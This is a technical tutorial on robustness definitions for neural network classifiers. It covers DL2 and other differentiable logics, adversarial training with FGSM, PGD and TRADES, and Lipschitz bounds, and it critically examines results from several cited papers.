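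Conversely, any network that satisfies CR without ties also satisfies ACR at a low enough temperature. Without ties, the true class's raw score leads by at least some positive number κ throughout the ball. With ten classes, a temperature of κ/2.28 or less then keeps its softmax score at 0.52 or above. A threshold of 0.52 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed raw lead. At temperature 1, it guarantees a lead of only 0.08, which is enough when a single rival has nearly all the remaining softmax score. If nine rivals share the remainder equally, the same threshold requires a lead of 2.28. Casadio and colleagues rate the interpretability of ACR as medium, below CR, because of the extra parameter. Reading η as a level of certainty is only as accurate as the match between the softmax scores and real probabilities.

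Without softmax, η is even less informative. Adding 10 to all ten raw scores changes neither the softmax scores nor the prediction, but it lets the true class meet a threshold 10 higher. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) defines the property on raw scores. One group of its MNIST networks classified 97.6% of test images correctly, yet an attack with ε = 0.1 found no violation on any test image, so misclassified images must have passed. With softmax and η > 0.5, a misclassified x̂ already violates ACR, and x̂ is in the ball, so it could pass only if the attack overlooked x̂ itself.

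The same check raises a question about the original 0.52. Fischer and colleagues write their constraint as a lower bound of 0.52 on the logarithm of the softmax score. No network could satisfy that, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. They also report that on CIFAR-10 the constraint held under attack for 99.95% of images, although the network classified only 92.18% correctly. A softmax threshold of 0.52 can't produce those two figures unless the attack missed obvious violations. A threshold on the raw score, which an earlier example in the paper uses, would be consistent with both the positive bound and the reported figures, but the paper doesn't make clear which score was used.

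In their theory, Casadio and colleagues apply the 0.52 threshold to softmax scores. Their experiments kept the threshold but left out softmax, so an output of 0.6 for the true class passes even if another class has an output of 40. The proof that approximate classification robustness implies classification robustness therefore does not cover the networks they trained.

### Turning the inequality into a penalty

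DL2 translates a formula into a penalty piece by piece. It turns a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product. To negate a formula, DL2 moves the negation inward until it reaches the comparisons, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a. Fischer and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the formula is true.

For ACR, the comparison η ≤ f(x)_y gives

penalty = max(0, η − f(x)_y).

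With η = 0.52, the loss is 0.12 for a score of 0.40, 0.11 for 0.41, and 0 for 0.60. The small improvement from 0.40 to 0.41, which did not change the argmax result, now lowers the loss.

The property can also be written with logarithms, as log f(x)_y ≥ log η. Fischer and colleagues chose this form for numerical stability. The plain and logarithmic penalties are zero for exactly the same networks, but they affect training differently. Let s be the softmax score of the true class. As the raw score of that class rises, the plain penalty falls at a rate of s(1 − s) and the logarithmic one at a rate of 1 − s. At s = 0.001, a severe violation, the rates are about 0.001 and 0.999, so the plain penalty barely corrects the worst mistakes.

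The logarithmic form also connects ACR to adversarial training. A softmax score of at least 0.52 for the true class is equivalent to a cross-entropy of at most 0.654, so ACR(ε, 0.52) holds exactly when the largest cross-entropy in the ball is at most 0.654. Adversarial training aims to reduce this maximum. Casadio and colleagues pair adversarial training with standard robustness, but the adversarial training objective is mathematically closer to ACR. The main difference is that the ACR penalty is zero once the score reaches the threshold, whereas adversarial training continues to reduce the loss.

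### From "for all" to a search

The penalty so far applies to one input, and ACR covers the whole ball. DL2 handles "for all" by looking for a counterexample. An input violates ACR if it is inside the ball and its true-class score is too low, so a direct translation of the violation, ignoring the borderline case of equality, gives the search the loss

max(0, |x − x̂| − ε) + max(0, f(x)_y − η).

Fischer and colleagues found this sum hard to minimise, because its two terms can differ greatly in size and the optimiser then works on only one. They removed the first term and relied on PGD's projection step to keep the search inside the ball. The search also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image.

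In each round of training, the program draws a batch of training images, uses PGD to look for a violating input near each one, and adjusts the weights to lower the ACR penalty at the inputs it found. DL2's search loss reaches zero as soon as the score falls to η, so the loss doesn't drive the search from a score of 0.51 to one of 0.05. The search therefore may not find the worst input, though people often describe it that way.

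The search makes training much slower. Fischer and colleagues report that constraints over a whole region increase training time by roughly a factor of ten. Their timings for ACR on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, at 419 seconds per pass through the training data with the constraint and 41 without it. On MNIST, the constraint increased the time from 14 to 866 seconds, a factor of roughly 60. They used 50 PGD steps on MNIST and only 7 on CIFAR-10.

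### The combined loss

A network trained only on the constraint would have no other reason to fit the data, so engineers add the penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = α · (prediction loss at x̂) + β · (constraint loss at the input the search found).

Casadio and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.2. Suppose the 7 gets a softmax score of 0.90 at x̂ and the search finds an image that gets 0.30. The prediction loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.105, and the constraint loss is 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22. The total is 0.105 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.149. If the search finds nothing below 0.52, the constraint loss is zero and only the prediction loss trains the network on that image.

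The ratio of β to α sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for the constraint, but its effect also depends on how large the penalty can get. The ACR penalty cannot exceed 0.52 with softmax, but it can exceed 100 with raw scores that go down to −100, so β = 0.2 gives the constraint far more influence with those scores. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues set the weighting from the sizes of the two losses' gradients, instead of fixing it, so that both losses have a comparable effect on the network's weights.

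### Does CR have a loss function?

Casadio and colleagues list CR as the only one of the four definitions without a loss function. In the text they limit the claim to DL2, where they say argmax rules it out. It is true that argmax can't serve as a training loss. It doesn't follow that CR has none, because CR can be stated without argmax. The true class wins exactly when it beats each of the others:

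f(x)_j < f(x)_y for every class j other than y.

With ten classes, this is nine comparisons joined by "and". Verifiers use the same form, which is why Marabou needed nine queries per image in the Vehicle tutorial. DL2's own rules turn the comparisons into a penalty:

sum over j ≠ y of max(0, f(x)_j − f(x)_y).

For the perturbed 7 with scores of 0.45 and 0.40, and all other digits below 0.40, the penalty is 0.05. It falls to 0.03 after the small improvement to 0.44 and 0.41, so it provides the gradient that argmax lacked, and it does not need η. In the ten-class example where the true class leads with 0.30, this penalty is zero, as CR requires, while the ACR penalty is 0.22.

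DL2 supported this rewriting from the start. The paper by Fischer and colleagues includes a query language in which a user can ask for an input that the network assigns to a given class, and DL2 expands "the class is y" into these comparisons. Fischer and colleagues used this expansion for queries and not in their training experiments, but DL2 applies the same translation to both. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues have since trained networks on CR in this form. Ekaterina Komendantskaya co-wrote both their paper and the original four-way comparison.

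If ties are allowed, the CR penalty is zero even for a network that gives all ten classes the same score. DL2's rule for strict inequalities adds a constant penalty for an exact tie, but a constant has no gradient either. An engineer can fix this by requiring a lead of at least κ, which changes each term to max(0, f(x)_j − f(x)_y + κ). This is a hinge loss, a standard penalty that is zero beyond a chosen margin and grows linearly below it. Like η, κ is an extra parameter whose meaning depends on the scale of the scores, but for any positive κ, zero loss guarantees CR, with or without softmax.

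Because Casadio and colleagues believed that CR had no loss function, they used data augmentation as a substitute for training on CR. Their comparison of CR with ACR is therefore partly a comparison of two training methods.

### Why ACR uses the true label

SR and LR can compare a perturbed output directly with f(x̂). ACR checks one of the ten scores, and Casadio and colleagues argue that the true label has to determine which one. Finding the network's own top class at x̂ would require argmax, the function ACR was meant to avoid. They prefer to compare with the network's own output, so they count reliance on the true label against both ACR and CR.

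Training does not need a gradient through argmax, which weakens the argument. A program can compute the predicted class at x̂, treat it as fixed for that training step, and penalise a low score for that class across the ball. The gradient then passes through the score.

A better reason to keep the label is that, with the predicted class, the penalty would train the network to be at least 52% confident in whatever it currently predicts, including its mistakes. Using the predicted class also would not make ACR a pure measure of stability, because an x̂ the network is uncertain about would fail however stable the output was. If the top score is 0.40 throughout the ball, for example, every input is below the 0.52 threshold.

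### Choosing a translation

DL2 is one of several differentiable logics, which turn logical formulas into functions that gradient methods can optimise. Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) uses the entire number line, so a statement can be more or less true as well as more or less false. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues propose, does the same.

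ACR tests one part of this choice well because it is a single comparison with no "and" or "or". DL2 gives a penalty of max(0, η − f(x)_y), while STL and QLL in effect use η − f(x)_y, which can go below zero. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the raw-score version for 24.2% of the tested images after training with DL2 and for 93.4% after training with STL or QLL. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues suggest that DL2 does worse partly because its gradient vanishes once the constraint holds. Their search for violations uses the gradient to increase the same penalty that training decreases. If the score at x̂ is 0.9, the DL2 penalty is zero there and nearby, so the gradient gives the search no direction, even if there is a violation further away.

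That objection applies more to their set-up than to the original DL2, where the search uses the negated constraint. There, at a score of 0.9, max(0, f(x)_y − 0.52) is 0.38 and has a usable gradient. In both set-ups, though, DL2 stops training at the threshold, which leaves no margin for inputs that the search missed. STL and QLL keep rewarding higher scores, so some of their advantage may come from training for more than the property requires.

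CR also requires deciding how to combine nine comparisons. Suppose that, for some perturbed image of a 7, the raw score for 1 is 3 higher than the score for 7, the score for 9 is 2 higher than the score for 7, and the scores for the other digits are far lower.

- Taking the maximum gives 3. Only the digit 1 affects the gradient, so training ignores the 9 until the 1 has dropped to its level.
- DL2's sum gives 5, and both digits affect the gradient. But if someone writes the comparison with the 1 twice, the penalty rises to 8, although the property is the same.
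- QLL uses a smooth version of the maximum. At its softness setting p = 1 the result is ln(e³ + e²), about 3.3, with roughly 73% of the gradient on the 1 and 27% on the 9.

A conjunction is "shadow-lifting" if improving any one part always improves the whole. The plain maximum lacks this property. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can be at once shadow-lifting, unaffected by repetition and independent of how the parts are grouped. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* compares seven logics, with many of the proofs checked by computer, and finds that none has every desirable property. In DL2, repeating a part can change the result. Gödel fuzzy logic is not shadow-lifting, and STL depends on grouping. QLL does not keep its value exactly the same under repetition. At any finite softness, that value can also stay positive when all nine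 comparisons hold by a small margin, whereas DL2's penalty is zero exactly when the property holds.

Even a small error in these rules can change what a network learns. A table in the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues gives DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, the reverse of DL2's original definitions. If "and" were a product, the CR penalty would drop to zero as soon as the true class scored higher than just one of the nine other classes.

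For CR on MNIST with ε = 0.2, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues report these averages over five training runs, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | No violation found by attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

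Gödel logic does best of the four under the attack, and QLL does worst. Yet Marabou found counterexamples for nearly every image it checked on the Gödel networks. The paper notes that an attack's success depends on the loss it follows, so a translation with poor gradients can make a network look robust by weakening the attack. QLL does best in the proofs, but its 46.0% result has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and the networks are small. The authors also say they can't fully explain why QLL does better.

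## Standard robustness

Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ), limits how far the output can move when the input moves by at most ε. Casadio and colleagues have published it in two forms, both of which cover every x in the ε-ball around x̂.

- Label form (2021): ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ δ, where y is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.
- Own-output form (2022): ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

If a network satisfies the label form, f(x) and f(x̂) are both within δ of y, so they are at most 2δ apart. The label form with δ therefore implies the own-output form with 2δ. The reverse implication also requires f(x̂) to be close to y. If f(x̂) is within γ of y and every output in the ball is within δ of f(x̂), then every output in the ball is within γ + δ of y.

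With softmax scores and the ℓ∞ norm, the label form with δ is the same condition as ACR with η = 1 − δ, because the distance to the label is always 1 minus the true class's score. For example, if the true class scores 0.97, it is 0.03 away from the 1 in the label. The other nine classes share the remaining 0.03, so none of them is more than 0.03 away from 0. Only the own-output form adds a new property, and "SR" below means that form.

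### Continuity with fixed numbers

Wurm describes SR as ε-δ-continuity at x̂. In calculus, a function is continuous at x̂ if for every δ > 0 there is some ε > 0 such that all inputs within ε of x̂ give outputs within δ of the output at x̂. SR requires this only for one chosen pair of ε and δ.

For fixed ε and δ, SR neither implies continuity nor follows from it. A ReLU network is continuous everywhere, so for any δ > 0 it satisfies SR at some ε, but that ε may be far too small to be useful. Continuity therefore doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Conversely, a function that jumps by 0.03 at x̂ is discontinuous there but can satisfy SR with δ = 0.05. SR limits the total change within the ball, but not how suddenly it happens. Lipschitz robustness limits both, and it implies SR with δ = εL.

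### Outputs without classes

SR doesn't use argmax, so it also applies to regression, where a network predicts a quantity. Suppose a network estimates a car's braking distance from its speed, and the speed sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s. If the network satisfies SR with ε = 0.5 m/s and δ = 2 m, a sensor error of that size changes the estimate by at most 2 m. An engineer can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing about neural networks.

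The example also shows that SR can forbid a correct change of quantity, just as CR can forbid a correct change of class. If the car slows down at 8 m/s², the true braking distance at speed v is v²/16 metres. This is 25.0 m at 20 m/s and 26.3 m at 20.5 m/s, so a perfect network satisfies SR at 20 m/s. But the distance is 100.0 m at 40 m/s and 102.5 m at 40.5 m/s, so the same network violates SR at 40 m/s. The engineer would need a larger δ at higher speeds.

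For regression, the label form replaces y with the correct value at x̂. A network that underestimates every braking distance by 10 m fails the label form but satisfies SR wherever the perfect network does, because subtracting a constant from every output doesn't affect the differences between outputs.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose another measure that needs no classes, a high-probability upper bound on a network's mean squared error over a dataset when noise perturbs the inputs. This measure is closer to the label form because mean squared error compares outputs with correct values, but it averages over the data, whereas SR covers the worst input in each ball. SR also suits controllers, and *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks it on one.

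### A network that ignores its input

A network that returns the same output for every input satisfies SR with δ = 0, at every x̂ and for every ε. An MNIST network that gives each digit a score of 0.1 regardless of the image therefore meets the strictest SR requirement, although it is useless as a classifier. It fails the label form for any δ below 0.9.

This follows from separating robustness from accuracy, which Casadio and colleagues wanted so that the weight β would control only robustness. For the stable classifier that misread a 7 as a 1, the label form with δ = 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 at x̂, entirely because of inaccuracy. The own-output form gives no penalty, so only the ordinary loss can correct the mistake.

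The separation is less complete during training because the penalty depends on two outputs. Suppose the true class scores 0.90 at x̂ and 0.30 at a perturbed input. Training can reduce the gap by raising the 0.30 or by lowering the 0.90. Lowering the 0.90 increases the ordinary loss, but if β is large enough, the reduction in the penalty can outweigh that increase.

Results from Flinkow and colleagues are consistent with this. Training for SR with a fuzzy logic raised the share of MNIST images that satisfied SR under attack from 0.49% to 92.18%, but it lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 86.27%. More images passed the SR attack than the network classified correctly, so at least 5.9% of the images passed even though the network misclassified them. Reporting only the 92.18% would hide these errors and the drop in accuracy.

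*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing et al., 2019) uses a constant classifier to show the same tension. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer alternates between "negative" and "positive" on consecutive intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on the original inputs, but a shift of at most ε can always move an input into a neighboring interval and change the classifier's answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, and no shift changes its answer. If an input counts as an error whenever some shift of at most ε makes the classifier's answer differ from the original label, the perfect classifier has an error rate of 100% and the constant one 50%.

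The example depends on classes that touch everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are much further apart than the usual ε, so the example doesn't show that robust image classifiers must be inaccurate.

### SR at every input

Casadio and colleagues consider SR desirable across the whole region that real data come from, and harmless outside it. SR lets the scores change gradually from one class to another, so requiring it everywhere doesn't force every input into the same class, as CR normally would.

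However, the choice of ε and δ can make SR almost as restrictive. Flinkow and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05 on MNIST. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so four steps of at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance can turn any image into any other. If a network satisfied SR at every possible image, no digit's score could differ by more than 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 between any two images. With softmax, the ten digits' lowest scores across all images add up to at most 1, so their highest scores could average at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the network could not be confident about all ten digits.

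Flinkow and colleagues avoid this problem because they train for SR only around the training images. If two balls overlapped, the outputs at their centres would have to be within 2δ of each other, but balls of this size around MNIST images of different digits don't overlap. SR at every input is therefore reasonable only if δ is large enough, relative to ε, for the output to change as much as the task requires.

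### The fast gradient sign method

Casadio and colleagues derived standard robustness (SR) from the goal of adversarial training, which needs a quick way to find damaging inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for this purpose. They argued that networks behave almost linearly near a typical input, so the gradient of the loss at x̂ closely approximates how the loss changes throughout the ball around x̂.

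For a linear classifier, the method is exact. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the raw score for the true class as a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.1 lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, the largest drop possible within the ℓ∞ ball. If the score was 0.50, it falls to 0.15, the probability of the true class falls from 0.62 to 0.54, and the cross-entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.62.

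Adversarial training of this classifier therefore needs no search. It can subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the true class's score and train on the result. The formula Goodfellow and colleagues print for this has the right sign for only one class, and for the other it makes the attack lower the loss instead of raising it.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained deeper networks on an equal mixture of the loss at x̂ and the loss at the FGSM image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The improvement was measured only against FGSM, and a stronger attack may find inputs that FGSM's single step misses.

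### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim of adversarial training as a single objective:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x̂, y) of [ max over |x − x̂| ≤ ε of loss(f(x), y) ].

The inner maximum describes an attack on one image, and the outer minimum describes training against it. In practice, each round of training works as follows.

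1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Choose a random starting point x in the ball around each image.
3. Replace x with Π(x + a · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))) several times, where a is a step size smaller than ε and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to it.
4. Compute the loss at the final x, using the original label y, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next round repeats the search, because the new weights may have different weak points. Step 3 is projected gradient descent (PGD).

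Small steps help when the loss isn't linear. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, ε is 0.3, and the loss rises until the brightness reaches 0.65 and then falls. FGSM jumps to 0.8, where the loss may be lower than it was at the start. With steps of 0.1, PGD moves to 0.6 and 0.7 and then alternates between them, so it stays within 0.05 of the peak. Casadio and colleagues describe PGD as repeated FGSM but leave out the smaller step and the projection. Taken literally, their formula could put the input 2ε away from x̂ after two steps, which the projection would prevent.

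PGD can still miss the true maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This is good evidence about such attacks but not a proof, and they accept that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

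### Does adversarial training aim at SR?

The min-max objective does not compare f(x) with f(x̂) and has no δ, so Casadio and colleagues had to add one. To test whether the objective matches standard robustness, as they propose, we can use the loss as the distance.

Requiring the cross-entropy to be at most δ throughout the ball gives

−ln f(x)_y ≤ δ, which is equivalent to f(x)_y ≥ e^(−δ).

This is ACR with η = e^(−δ), so the earlier match between a cross-entropy of 0.654 and η = 0.52 extends to every threshold. The equivalence follows from the formulas, but Casadio and colleagues don't state it. It also uses the word "distance" loosely, because cross-entropy isn't symmetric.

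A low worst-case loss implies SR. If the cross-entropy is at most δ throughout the ball, the true class scores at least e^(−δ) there, so no class's score can vary by more than 1 − e^(−δ). To guarantee that no score moves by more than 0.05, the cross-entropy has to stay below about 0.051.

SR doesn't imply a low loss. The constant network that gives every digit 0.1 satisfies SR with δ = 0, but its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. The stable classifier that misclassifies a 7 has a loss of up to 2.66 in the ball. Adversarial training pushes both networks to change even though they already satisfy SR. Its objective therefore fits the 2021 form of SR, which uses the label, much better than the 2022 form, which uses the network's own output. Casadio and colleagues changed the formula, but their 2022 summary table still pairs adversarial training with SR alone.

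Mądry and colleagues describe their goal in terms of classification, writing that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. For a single image, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) is small enough, because the true class then scores more than 0.5 throughout the ball and CR holds. A small average loss over many images guarantees less. If the true worst-case loss averages 0.1, up to 14% of the images could still have a loss of 0.693 or more. PGD may also miss the maximum, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

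### TRADES

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, TRADES, is closer to SR. It minimises the average of

loss(f(x̂), y) + (1/λ) · max over |x − x̂| ≤ ε of loss(f(x̂), f(x)).

The first term compares the output at x̂ with the label, and the second compares the outputs at x̂ and x. The weight 1/λ has the same role as β. Zhang and colleagues also describe a related method, Adversarial Logit Pairing, which penalises the Euclidean distance between f(x̂) and f(x) directly. Neither method has a δ, so both keep reducing differences that SR would allow.

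TRADES uses cross-entropy for both terms. If f(x̂) takes the place of the label, the cross-entropy between two identical outputs is zero only if one class has a score of 1. For the constant network with scores of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Subtracting the cross-entropy of f(x̂) with itself gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero exactly when the two outputs agree. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence is at most 2δ² throughout the ball, no softmax score changes by more than δ, so SR holds under ℓ∞. For example, a KL divergence of at most 0.005 guarantees SR with δ = 0.05.

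The second term compares the two outputs with each other, so it doesn't need labels, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also use unlabelled data. However, the search can't start at x̂, because the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise before the first step. An attack that tries to maximise the distance in SR has the same problem at x̂.

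Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ and measured accuracy on the original test images and under a PGD attack, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The averages, in per cent, were:

| 1/λ | MNIST, original | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 | 91.09 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 99.28 | 94.75 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

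A higher weight hardly reduces ordinary accuracy on MNIST but reduces it by nearly ten points on CIFAR-10. In the example with alternating intervals, as the weight becomes very high, the classifier approaches one that always outputs "positive".

In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, TRADES at 1/λ = 6 had 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, against 47.04% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was lower, at 84.92% against 87.30%. The accuracies under attack measure true-label CR. They show that penalising movement of the output can help preserve the correct class, but they don't measure how far the outputs moved, so they can't be read as SR results for any δ.

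### What δ means

Casadio and colleagues rate the interpretability of SR as medium because it needs a second parameter, δ. How easy δ is to understand depends mostly on what the outputs represent.

For softmax scores under ℓ∞, δ = 0.05 means that no class's score changes by more than five percentage points. If 0.05 moves from one class to another, the size of the change depends on the norm: 0.05 under ℓ∞, about 0.07 under ℓ2 and 0.10 under ℓ1.

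For raw scores, δ is much harder to interpret. With the δ = 10 that Casadio and colleagues used, one score can fall by 10 while another rises by 10, so a lead of 19 can become a deficit of 1. With two classes, the softmax score of the initially leading class would then drop from almost 1 to 0.27, and the network would still satisfy SR. If all the scores instead rise by 50, SR fails although the softmax scores are unchanged.

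The upper limit of 100 on each score also affects the result. If the score before limiting is 150 and a perturbation lowers it to 110, the network returns 100 both times. Training could therefore satisfy SR partly by pushing scores beyond the limits, where changes in them no longer affect the output.

For physical outputs, δ has units, and an engineer can often take it from an existing tolerance, such as the 2 m of braking distance. A single δ may not suit a network with several outputs. If a controller returns a speed in metres per second and a steering angle in degrees, δ = 2 under ℓ∞ allows changes of up to 2 m/s and 2°, which need not be equally serious. The engineer can instead set a separate limit for each output. These limits are still linear inequalities, so a verifier such as Marabou can handle them.

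## Lipschitz robustness

Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L), requires ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · |x − x̂| for every x in the ε-ball around x̂. The limit on the output change shrinks as x approaches x̂, whereas under SR it is δ throughout the ball. With L = 0.5, a score may change by at most 0.05 if the input moves by 0.1, and by at most 0.005 if it moves by 0.01. LR therefore rules out any jump in the output at x̂, including the small jumps that SR allows.

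### One centre, every pair, every input

People use the word "Lipschitz" for conditions that compare different pairs of inputs.

- LR at x̂ compares each input in the ball with the centre x̂.
- Lipschitz continuity on the ball compares every pair of inputs in it, so ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · |x − x′| for all x and x′ in the ball.
- Global Lipschitz continuity makes the same comparison for every pair of possible inputs. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant.

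Casadio et al. and Wurm define Lipschitz robustness by comparing points with a single centre. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, a 2026 paper on control policies, instead defines local Lipschitz continuity over all pairs of points in a neighbourhood.

Wurm shows that the single-centre condition is weaker by using a function that returns x if x is rational and 0 otherwise. Its value at any x differs from its value at 0 by at most |x|, so it satisfies LR at 0 with L = 1 for every ε. But the function returns 0.1 at x = 0.1 and 0 at irrational numbers arbitrarily close to 0.1, so no L can bound the change in value by L times the distance. Every ball around 0 contains nonzero rational numbers where the function jumps in the same way, so the function is not Lipschitz on any of these balls.

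A ReLU network can't compute that function, but it can have a milder form of the same problem. Let f(x) = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.09), x̂ = 0 and ε = 0.1. The output is 0 up to x = 0.09, then rises to 0.1 at x = 0.1. It never exceeds |x| in the ball, so LR holds with L = 1. But between 0.095 and 0.1 the output rises by 0.05 while the input changes by only 0.005, so Lipschitz continuity on the ball requires L = 10. If the system receives 0.095 instead of 0, it is ten times as sensitive to further changes in the input as the LR result might suggest.

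If LR holds at every possible x̂ with the same L, it limits how much the output can change between any two inputs. As with SR at every input, short steps connect the two inputs, and the limits on the output change over each step add up to L times the whole distance. Wurm notes that LR at every input is therefore the same as global Lipschitz continuity.

Requiring LR only around the training points is much weaker than requiring it everywhere. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) uses the weaker requirement as its definition of robustness. In one of the paper's examples, the training points 0 and 1 belong to different classes, and the function jumps from one class to the other halfway between them. The output is constant within 0.49 of either point, so LR holds there with L = 0. But the function has no global Lipschitz constant, because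 of the jump.

Lassance and colleagues also argue that a small global constant conflicts with the training data. If a network reproduces the labels exactly, some score must change from 0 to 1 between any two images of different classes. The closest such pair that Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart under ℓ∞, so L must be at least 1/0.212, or about 4.7. The same calculation gives 10.6 for SVHN. These bounds apply only if the network fits the labels exactly. A network can classify the images correctly with a smaller L, because dividing all the scores by 10 divides L by 10 and leaves every prediction unchanged, although it also shrinks the lead of the top class.

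### Why the label form fails

The 2021 version of LR compared the output with the label y, requiring ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ L · |x − x̂|. The ball contains x̂, where the right-hand side is zero, so the network has to output the label exactly there. Softmax scores are always positive, so the true class's score is always below 1. No softmax classifier can therefore satisfy this form at any image, however large L is.

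The problem extends beyond x̂ itself. If the true class scores 0.97 throughout the ball, the output is 0.03 from the label under ℓ∞. With L = 10, the condition fails at every input less than 0.003 from x̂ and holds further out, so it is strictest where the perturbation is smallest. The label form of SR doesn't have this problem, because δ allows an imperfect score. A regression network can satisfy the label form of LR only if it fits each training value exactly, including any measurement noise. The 2022 formula uses f(x̂) instead of the label, so both sides are zero at x̂ and the condition holds there automatically.

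### Penalising violations

DL2 translates the 2022 formula into the penalty

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L · |x − x̂|).

Casadio and colleagues trained with this penalty using L = 10, ε = 0.1 and PGD. If the input moves by 0.02, the formula allows the output to move by up to 0.2, so an output change of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.1.

The penalty gives little weight to violations near the centre. If L = 10 and the output changes twice as fast as allowed, the penalty is 1 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 0.001, although both inputs break the limit by the same factor. Penalising the ratio of output change to input change would give both the same penalty.

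### Bounding the layers

A penalty on sampled inputs can't guarantee LR. Many methods instead limit the network's global Lipschitz constant, which guarantees LR around every x̂ and for every ε. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch distances by at most 6. In general, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant.

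Under ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, notes that ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1. Errors in these constants also multiply across layers. Using 1 when the true constant is 1.1 makes the bound for 20 such layers too small by a factor of 6.7. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, includes corrected constants for common activation functions.

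The product can also be much too large. A small network from Wurm's paper computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) and returns h₁ − h₂. The result is always x, so the true constant is 1. The product bound is higher:

- The first layer has weights 1 and −1. It turns a change of t into the pair (t, −t), which has length √2 · t, so its constant is √2.
- ReLU has a constant of 1.
- The output layer also has weights 1 and −1, so its constant is √2.

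The product is √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, twice the true value. The bound allows for both neurons passing on the change at once, although only one is active at any nonzero x. Ten copies of this network in sequence still return x, but their product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If training forces the product for one copy down to 1 while the two neurons still contribute equally, the network can return at most x/2. Training with a loose bound can therefore restrict the network more than LR requires.

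The product bound can also be loose because layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer doubles one input and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the network as a whole never increases a distance.

Semidefinite programming can correct this second error. It finds the smallest L for which a matrix built from the weights of all the layers satisfies a condition on its eigenvalues. The condition relies on ReLU's slope always being between 0 and 1. For the network that doubles and halves, this gives the exact constant, 1. For the network that returns x, the slope limits alone still give 2, because they don't exclude a slope of 1 for both neurons at once. Casadio and colleagues cite work by Pauli and co-authors that builds such a program into training. The matrix grows with the number of neurons,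 so the method requires a lot of computation for large networks.

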